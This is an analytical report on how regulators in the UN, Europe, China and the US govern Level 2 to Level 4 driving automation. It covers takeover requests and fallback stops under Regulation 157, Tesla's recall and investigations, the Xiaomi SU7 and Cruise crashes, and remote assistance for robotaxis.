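The original regulation left paragraphs blank for hands-off driving, and UNECE soon filled them in. A first set of amendments, binding since September 2025 according to a United Nations notice (2025), covers systems that start manoeuvres themselves or do not issue hands-on requests. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation. Such systems were already common elsewhere. Hua and colleagues put global sales of cars with this more advanced Level 2 technology at about 2 million in 2023.

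A second set goes further by letting the car overtake without asking the driver, who may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it everywhere else, including in towns. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption, and after the usual six-month wait it should take effect around the start of 2027.

UN delegates have also worked on extending hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions and no same-level junctions or crossings. Drivers could keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but the car would have to prompt them to put their hands back on at least seven seconds before such a stretch ends. The manufacturer would also have to show that the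 system is safe around cyclists, who may be allowed on these roads. The working party sent this change, which applies to the first set of amendments, to a vote in November 2026.

ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) says the amendments create a grey zone between assistance and automation. In it, Mütze says the driver remains "100% legally responsible" for what the car does. That overstates the law, since a court can also hold the manufacturer liable for a defective design, but the practical complaint is sound. The amendments give the driver less to do and still expect a quick response, and the main safeguard is a camera that cannot detect when the driver's mind is wandering.

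Some governments have doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes a UN session in January at which China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that earlier versions of the rules were safe enough. Norway asked something similar, and worried that hands-off driving was bringing assistance too close to full automation. The official leading the drafting replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The chair said that safety data from any country would be welcome, which means that delegates were extending the rules without being able to say how well the previous ones had worked.

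### China and the United States

China has been writing its own mandatory standard. Its industry ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would require Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, with a planned start in 2027. In January 2026, China's representative said the standard was still under development. Like Regulation 171, it would require carmakers to pass tests before selling a car.

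The United States has no federal standard for how a carmaker must monitor Level 2 drivers or how soon it must warn them. Koopman notes that many state laws regulate only Levels 3 to 5, so they do not cover Level 2 either. A company can avoid those laws by declaring that a human supervisor is responsible, even if its car drives much like a robotaxi.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall. ETSC wants a similar central agency to monitor these crashes in Europe, and says the EU is "driving blind" without one. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authority that approved the car, but no EU body brings the reports together and investigates them. The American system is better for learning from crashes, but the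 lessons come only after crashes have happened.

### The Autopilot recall

The largest test of the American approach began in August 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. NHTSA found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. Judging by the takeover experiments, most attentive drivers could have responded in time.

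NHTSA saw this as more than a failing of the drivers. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because the company combined weak checks on the driver with software that could be used almost anywhere.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all that it had sold in the United States, and updated their software remotely. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when a driver used the steering feature away from motorways or approached traffic lights. It also suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not confine the feature to motorways, which would have been the more direct remedy.

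NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. It had learned of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. That number shows little without the distance those cars had driven, since some crashes would occur even with an excellent remedy. NHTSA was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. This concern is harder to answer, because a safeguard that drivers can turn off will probably not restrain those who most need it.

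### Whether reminders make drivers attentive

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in March 2024. It rated one system, from Lexus, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The Tesla systems it tested ran software from before the recall. The ratings compare each design with the institute's own criteria for monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures, so they do not show which cars crash more.

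In a study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in September 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month each and together covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the torque sensor to detect. After the first week, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%.

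The drivers also did more things unrelated to driving as the weeks went by, so that fall doesn't prove the reminders were working. They had learned how long they could go without paying attention and how little they had to do to avoid a reminder. With only 14 drivers the exact percentage is uncertain, but the pattern fits earlier research. Mütze cites a study in which people with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In another, drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used the system.

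A simple count of warnings or lockouts is a poor measure of safety because it can fall either when drivers pay more attention or when they become practised at avoiding them. A record of where drivers were looking is needed to distinguish the two.

When investigators attribute a crash to an inattentive driver, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. If either answer is no, the design contributed to the crash along with the driver.

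### The open investigations into Tesla

NHTSA is now investigating Tesla's more capable software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights but is still Level 2. The investigation that has gone furthest concerns poor visibility. It began in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in conditions such as glare and fog. By July 2026 NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, which Electrek describes as one step short of a forced recall. The upgrade means that the regulator thought the first evidence worth pursuing, but it does not establish a defect. The problem is largely that drivers cannot know the system's operating limits, such as how much glare the cameras can tolerate.

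NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars, because the software had broken traffic laws. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Investigators are also examining how the software behaves at railway crossings.

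NHTSA set out to learn, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to step in. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly pulls away, even an attentive driver may have only a second or so to brake, and better monitoring would not help much. Koopman would call it a design defect if a car behaves in a way that an ordinary driver cannot correct in time, however attentive the driver was supposed to be.

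In June 2026 NHTSA also began looking into a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. A driver has a reason to blame the system, so the car's data will be better evidence of what was switched on.

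### Would drivers just switch it off?

Carmakers object that strict monitoring can backfire. If the car warns or blocks drivers too often, they may switch off a feature that was helping them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that drivers turn the software off to text and then turn it back on, so for a while the car has neither the software running nor an attentive driver. In December 2025 he said that the latest version would allow texting in some traffic conditions.

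People switch off safety features that annoy them. IIHS researchers who inspected cars at dealers' service centres found automatic crash prevention switched on in 93% of them. Lane-keeping systems, which beep or tug at the wheel much more often, were on in only 51%. In 1974 the US Congress abandoned a rule that had stopped new cars from starting until people in the front fastened their seat belts, because owners hated it.

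Level 2 assistance is different because a driver who turns it off has to steer again, whereas one who silences a lane warning is simply rid of an annoyance. The drivers in the Tesla study put up with thousands of warnings and adapted to them. A month is too short to show whether owners would eventually stop using the assistance, but nothing in the results suggests they would be quick to do so.

The objection also holds only if the feature makes people safer. In July 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars that found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking does prevent them, and it keeps working when the driver turns off the steering assistance. On this evidence, a driver who stops using Level 2 out of irritation loses some comfort but probably little safety.

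A driver who is determined to text, as in Musk's example, is probably safer if the car is steering. But a lenient system may also lead people to text who would otherwise have watched the road. Drivers are distracted more often with assistance switched on, which suggests that there are many such people.

The complaint about nagging is most persuasive when the driver has done nothing wrong, as with the half of the Tesla warnings that went to people with a hand on the wheel. A better sensor can reduce these unnecessary warnings while still alerting inattentive drivers, and Regulation 171 already allows a later hands-on request if a camera confirms that the driver's eyes are on the road. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Musk instead agreed with a Twitter user who wanted to exempt drivers with more than 10,000 miles of experience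 from the hands-on alerts, and that NHTSA looked into the plan. Since drivers tend to become less attentive the longer they use these systems, the exemption would have covered many of the drivers who most needed the alerts.

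## Handing control back to the driver, and stopping if nobody answers

A Level 3 car has to recognise its own limits, ask for help early enough and stop safely if no help comes. The most detailed rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without supervision. United Nations treaty records show that it took effect in January 2021 and list 57 parties. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself during a fallback stop.

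In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz won the first approval, for its Drive Pilot feature. It went on sale in Germany the following May, in the S-Class and the electric EQS, and drove at up to 60 km/h in motorway traffic. A version sold from early 2025 could drive at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build. The company described this as a pause and focused on a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

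### What triggers a takeover request

Regulation 157 lets the system switch on only if the driver is belted in and available, the self-checks find no fault, the weather is suitable and the road has a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car must normally send a takeover request at once.

For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, the car must send the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, it only has to send the request when it detects the problem. This is a much weaker requirement, because the car may not detect roadworks just beyond a bend until it is close to them.

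The driver can also set off a request by leaving the seat for more than a second, unbuckling the belt, using the indicator or pressing a pedal firmly.

Sleep is harder to detect. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of them in the past 30 seconds, it gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it sends the takeover request. Someone who nods off just after showing two signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 95 km/h the car covers about 1.45 kilometres in 55 seconds. Under the Level 2 rules, a car begins to stop after the driver has looked away for 18 seconds, but it depends on the driver throughout that time, whereas the Level 3 car is still supposed to be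 driving competently.

### From the first warning to the stop

The table applies the regulation's limits to a car travelling at Drive Pilot's top speed of 95 km/h, with no obstacle ahead and nobody responding. A manufacturer may escalate sooner or wait longer before stopping.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound or vibration, and films or games on the car's own screens stop | 0 m |
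| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes more urgent and must now include vibration or another physical cue | 106 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The fallback stop begins and the hazard lights come on | 264 m |
| 13 s | The car may normally start changing lanes to reach a safer place | 325 m |
| 16.6 s | The car is stationary, if it has braked steadily at 4 m/s² | 351 m |

The regulation asks manufacturers to aim for no more than 4 m/s² of braking in the fallback stop, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the whole sequence then takes

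$$d = 10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

metres. That comes to 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. No car can count on seeing half a kilometre of clear road ahead, so the ten seconds cannot mean that the hazard is at least ten seconds away. They are the minimum time the driver has before the car gives up waiting.

Until then the system must keep driving. It has to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it can reach, whether or not anyone has answered. Suppose it detects the cones 150 metres ahead at 95 km/h. Without braking, it would reach them in 5.7 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 87 metres to stop, so it can wait about 2.4 seconds before braking and still stop in front of the cones before the ten seconds are up.

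Severe failures, when the driver matters most, are an exception. If the car loses electrical power, brake function or tyre pressure, the regulation allows it to begin the fallback stop immediately and to fall short of the normal requirements. The car must still aim to make a safe handover to the driver possible.

The car should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane. It then keeps its hazard lights on and will not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the car is restarted. Mercedes added an automatic emergency call and automatic door unlocking so that rescuers could reach a driver who had fallen ill.

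### What counts as taking over

A driver can end the system's control by steering with enough force, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car but leaves the system on, and triggers a takeover request if the press is firm enough. This prevents an accidental press from leaving nobody steering. The driver can also use an off switch, which must be protected against accidental use.

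During a takeover request, the driver can take back control just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or facing the driving task. In the takeover experiments, people could meet a test like this well before they understood the scene.

Once the driver has taken over, the car must not switch to a Level 2 mode that continues to steer or control speed. It may fade out its steering help gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds therefore takes over from a system that was still working, and may not yet have seen hazards such as traffic cones. Looking for a few more seconds first would often be safer, but the warning becomes more urgent after four seconds at the latest, which encourages people to hurry.

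### Emergencies too sudden for a handover

If another vehicle cuts in or an obstacle suddenly appears, the driver may not have time to take over. Regulation 157 defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The system must respond to such a risk without the driver, by braking as hard as necessary or swerving. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors can check that the other lane is safe and the swerve is at least as safe as braking.

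The car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block driver input that would cause a collision, so a startled driver may be unable to steer into the next lane. When the emergency is over, the system continues to drive.

For cut-ins, the regulation specifies which collisions the system must avoid. If $v$ is the speed difference in metres per second, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that moves into its lane when the time to collision is more than

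$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds.}$$

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² is just enough to remove the speed difference, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The rule assumes that the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

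Pedestrians have weaker protection at higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at a slow walking pace. Above that speed, it only needs strategies to reduce the chance of a collision. A road worker who steps out from the cones therefore has a firmer guarantee from the original Drive Pilot than from a system driving at 95 km/h.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

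A fatal crash in China shows how little time a Level 2 driver may get. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete post on a motorway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three university students. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's motorway assistance. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi published this timeline three days later:

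| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switches on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The brake pedal is at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the post, with a last confirmed speed of about 97 km/h |

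The obstacle warning came roughly two to four seconds before impact. If the car slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h, it covered between 60 and 120 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 87 metres to stop from 116 km/h. With two seconds' warning, the car was already too close to stop, while with four, the driver had about a second to start braking hard.

The driver took over in about a second, which is as fast as people react when driving by hand. Harder braking would have reduced the impact speed, but the driver had to brake, steer and understand an unfamiliar road layout almost at once. The last reminder to hold the wheel had come more than seven minutes earlier, too early to help with the roadworks. Xiaomi said the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

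The timeline is the company's own account, based on data it gave to the police. It does not cover how the fire started or whether the doors could be opened from outside, which the victims' relatives wanted to know. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard SU7s, the version involved in the crash. According to the recall notice, the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. Xiaomi corrected this with a software update. Although the recall establishes that the product had a weakness, it does not establish what caused this crash.

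A car approved under Regulation 157 would have had to be able to stop for the closed lane by itself. At 116 km/h, waiting ten seconds for the driver and then making a fallback stop would take 452 metres, so it could not have relied on that sequence either. It would have had to detect the barriers in time and brake while the takeover request was still sounding. Classifying the SU7 as Level 3 would not have given it that ability, and a Level 3 system that failed to recognise the barriers would also have hit them, probably with a driver who was paying even less attention.

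### Is Level 3 a mistake?

Critics of Level 3 say it encourages people to disengage and then requires them to recover quickly. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said in 2017 that the company, when it was still Google's self-driving project, had abandoned a motorway feature after filming employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. It decided to build cars that needed no driver. The takeover experiments support the criticism, since even people who responded in time often handled the car badly.

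Defenders can reply that drivers in those experiments had a fixed deadline to take over and had to avoid the crash themselves. Under Regulation 157, the driver has at least ten seconds in most cases, and the car stops if they do nothing. A slow response then causes an unnecessary stop, which is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but usually much better than driving into the roadworks.

Asking the driver to take over, and stopping if nobody answers, works as long as the system detects the problem and can still drive. If the car misreads traffic cones without detecting the error, it won't request a takeover. A Level 4 car has the same weakness, and a passenger asleep in the back would be no more help. The weakness specific to Level 3 is that a distracted driver may have to take over within moments of a severe failure. Manufacturers can make such emergencies rarer by fitting backup brakes,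 steering and power supplies, as Mercedes did for Drive Pilot.

Stopping in the lane is also more dangerous at higher speeds. In a traffic jam, the vehicles behind are moving slowly, so a stop may cause little trouble, but on a fast, dark motorway it could cause a serious rear-end collision. The requirement to change lanes helps only if there is a shoulder and a gap in the traffic.

If a developer solved all these problems, the person would have nothing left to do in an emergency and the feature would in effect be Level 4. Level 3 is therefore easiest to defend where it comes closest to Level 4, on a narrow range of roads and at low speeds. Those limits also make it less useful to buyers. Drive Pilot's poor sales suggest that many buyers would rather have a cheaper Level 2 system that works in more places, even though they have to supervise it.

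### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two broader sets of rules, UN Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which is slightly misleading because they also cover Level 3 features that need a person. They do not cover assisted driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* points out, so a system like the SU7's falls outside them.

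The two texts share their technical content but have different legal effects. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and both countries voted for the regulation. It does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

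Regulation 185 belongs to the older agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of those governments object.

The rules divide automated features by whether they need a "fallback user", the person who must take over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, gives the official labels as ADSF-1 for features that need such a person and ADSF-2 for those that do not. Before handing over, an ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the end of a fallback stop.

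The official guidance on these requirements was still a draft when delegates voted. One proposal from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the European Transport Safety Council, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would divide the area relevant to driving into zones, such as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The user might have to look at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation. That could be a better test than Regulation 157's single sign of attention, since someone about to change lanes needs to know what is behind them.

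Another British proposal deals with people who direct traffic, such as police officers. If one of them signals the car to pull over or avoid a road, an ADSF-1 feature could hand control to the fallback user. This is reasonable if the user has time to work out what the officer wants. If not, the car still has to manage the situation while it waits.

#### A safety case instead of fixed pass marks

Regulation 157 contains many numbers that an approval authority can test, such as the ten-second wait and the 0.35-second reaction time. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told delegates the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe within its operating limits.

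A manufacturer might use simulator trials, track tests and road data to argue that its takeover request gives users enough time. The argument can cover a wide range of drivers and roads, which a single number cannot. But the authority has to judge whether the evidence is good, and a weak trial can look convincing. The European Commission proposed guidance that the people in such trials should resemble the expected users and not just be engineers. That would rule out relying on company test drivers, who respond unusually fast. The Commission also proposed removing references to user numbers and sample-size methods from a passage about testing fallback responses. Another passage would still encourage manufacturers to justify their number of participants.

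The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this means little without objective criteria for measuring it. It also wanted independent experts or the regulator to check each safety case, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the case could otherwise become an unreviewed statement by the manufacturer. This second objection is stronger in the United States than under Regulation 185, which requires an approval authority to assess the case before the car goes on sale. The assessment will still depend heavily on the manufacturer's evidence, however.

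Data reported after the cars are sold could show whether the arguments were right. Consumer Reports asked that crash reports state whether the system had sent a takeover request or begun a fallback stop, and that companies disclose the distance driven with the system on.

The rules have a reporting gap that matters for Level 3. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April, notes that a manufacturer need not report a fallback stop that ends in an unsafe place, and that the rules do not define such a place. The manufacturer also need not report conflicts with other traffic during the stop. A car that halts in a live lane could therefore count as having completed its fallback successfully. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operating limits, but without reports of the failures, regulators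 will find it hard to judge how often they succeed.

Delegates left several other questions for later, including what should happen when a car switches from automated driving to driver assistance. Regulation 157 forbids the car from making that switch automatically after a takeover. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls for the fallback user's role to be clear and consistent between countries.

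#### China's standard

China is preparing its own mandatory safety standard for automated driving, separate from its planned rules for Level 2. In January 2026, its representative told UN delegates that the standard builds on the UN's draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. Press reports say that the standard will apply from July 2027, but that date is less certain than the link to the UN draft, which the Chinese government stated itself.

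Chinese regulators have allowed Level 3 only in small steps. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two models for trials on specified roads, a Changan limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h in Beijing. Companies chosen for the trials operate the cars, so private buyers cannot yet use the feature.

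## Remote staff who help driverless vehicles

A Level 4 taxi that meets the misplaced cones has no driver to warn, and its passenger may be asleep or unable to drive. The global UN rules class this as a feature without a fallback user. The car has to brake by itself. Once it has stopped, it may be unable to work out a way past the cones, and a remote worker, perhaps in another country, can help. Remote workers usually get hesitant or stationary cars moving again rather than prevent crashes, which takes faster reactions than a remote link allows.

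### Driving, advising and monitoring

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link, so a delayed signal can cause a crash. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or suggests a path, but the software still drives and may reject the advice. Fleet monitoring means tracking the vehicles' condition and connections, and sending a tow truck or field crew when a vehicle gets stuck.

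Much of the public evidence about American practice comes from Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief revealed at a Senate hearing a day later that some of the robotaxi company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. At the same hearing, Farrah described a driverless vehicle as one that drives without any expectation of human supervision. The two statements are compatible if remote staff only respond to the cars' requests for information, as Waymo says they do.

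Markey published the companies' replies. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that staff at Aurora, a trucking company, could only advise its trucks. Five other companies also ruled out remote driving, and Tesla was the only one among them all to allow it. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. This looks more like slow remote driving than advice, though Waymo had used it only in training.

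### One request for help

Suppose a driverless taxi's lane is closed and the only way round the cones crosses a solid line. The software classifies the situation as ambiguous and sends a request to the control centre, so staff don't have to notice the problem first. A Motional robotaxi would typically stop and wait, while a Waymo may keep driving and resolves most of its requests before anyone answers.

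Waymo's system passes a car's request for help to an available agent with the right certification. Motional's agents see the car's proposed plan and the view from its outside cameras. They can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row. The car checks that path against its sensors when it moves. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path. If Aurora's trucks get no answer, they make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. If the advice does not solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car.

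A car can use its sensors to confirm that a path suggested by a remote worker is clear, but it often asks for help because it cannot interpret what it senses, and then it may have no independent way to check the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes such a case from a federal investigation, in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The senator's staff wonder whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but they offer no evidence of either.

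### Delays, staffing and requests

Four of the companies gave Markey's office typical figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company and location of staff | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility, Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Waymo, United States | 150 ms |
| Nuro, United States | 200 ms |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms |
| Motional, Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |

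May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox, another robotaxi company, one of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the longer delay when Waymo's remote staff work from the Philippines as a safety risk, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The extra tenth of a second matters much less when staff advise the car rather than drive it. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", and most of that must be the time the agent takes to look and decide. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 14 metres in a second. Moving the staff closer would not make them quick enough to prevent a collision, and Waymo accepts that remote assistance is not designed to do that.

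Waymo (2026) put the number of agents on duty at any time at about 70, for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were busy all the time, the average ride could receive at most

$$\frac{70 \times 168 \times 3600}{400{,}000} \approx 106 \text{ seconds}$$

of a person's attention. That rules out continuous supervision, but it leaves room for several short requests on every ride.

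None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software. Motional disclosed only what the requests were about. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but these percentages don't show how many requests there were. In November 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had disclosed that its cars began a remote session every four to five miles and received help 2–4% of the time. It had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles.

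Outsiders need to know how often a company's cars request help to judge whether it has enough staff for a surge in requests, such as when a power cut darkens traffic lights across a city. A lower rate does not necessarily mean a safer car, since a cautious car that requests help early may be safer than one that rarely does. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill to set standards for the staff's location, qualifications and delays, and to require companies to report.

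### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), disclosed those figures while it was dealing with the worst crash in its history. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road, blocked by oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

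| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman in the next lane, and the robotaxi keeps its speed |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead, when immediate braking would still have avoided her |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
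| 1.83 s | The car sets off towards the roadside with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The car detects its wheels slipping and begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The second movement was the fallback stop, in which the car was pulling over and might have continued for up to 30 metres. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The engineers Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, so the system was apparently working as designed but with incorrect information about the scene. They conceded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

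The car paused for a twentieth of a second before moving off. A signal takes three times as long to reach Waymo's American staff, so no remote worker could have stepped in before the dragging began. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed remote approval to move again. This seems right for a city street, where a waiting car only blocks a lane, though on a motorway it might cause a crash. The industry has not settled on such a rule. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it, but did not explain how the cars check that no one is underneath.

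#### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's interview notes record that one remote worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes don't establish this, because someone could have seen these things without realising that the woman was still under the car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, never interviewed either worker; one declined and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

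#### What Cruise told regulators

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024), shows that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash, before the company briefed the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. While preparing for the briefing, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but the connection kept failing and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

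Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the crash. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. Meanwhile, its communications team was telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise's later admission is also hard to reconcile with the finding. In November 2024, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S.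 Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

#### The sanctions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because they might wrongly try to move to the roadside after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) reports that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting. The criminal case led to a further $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

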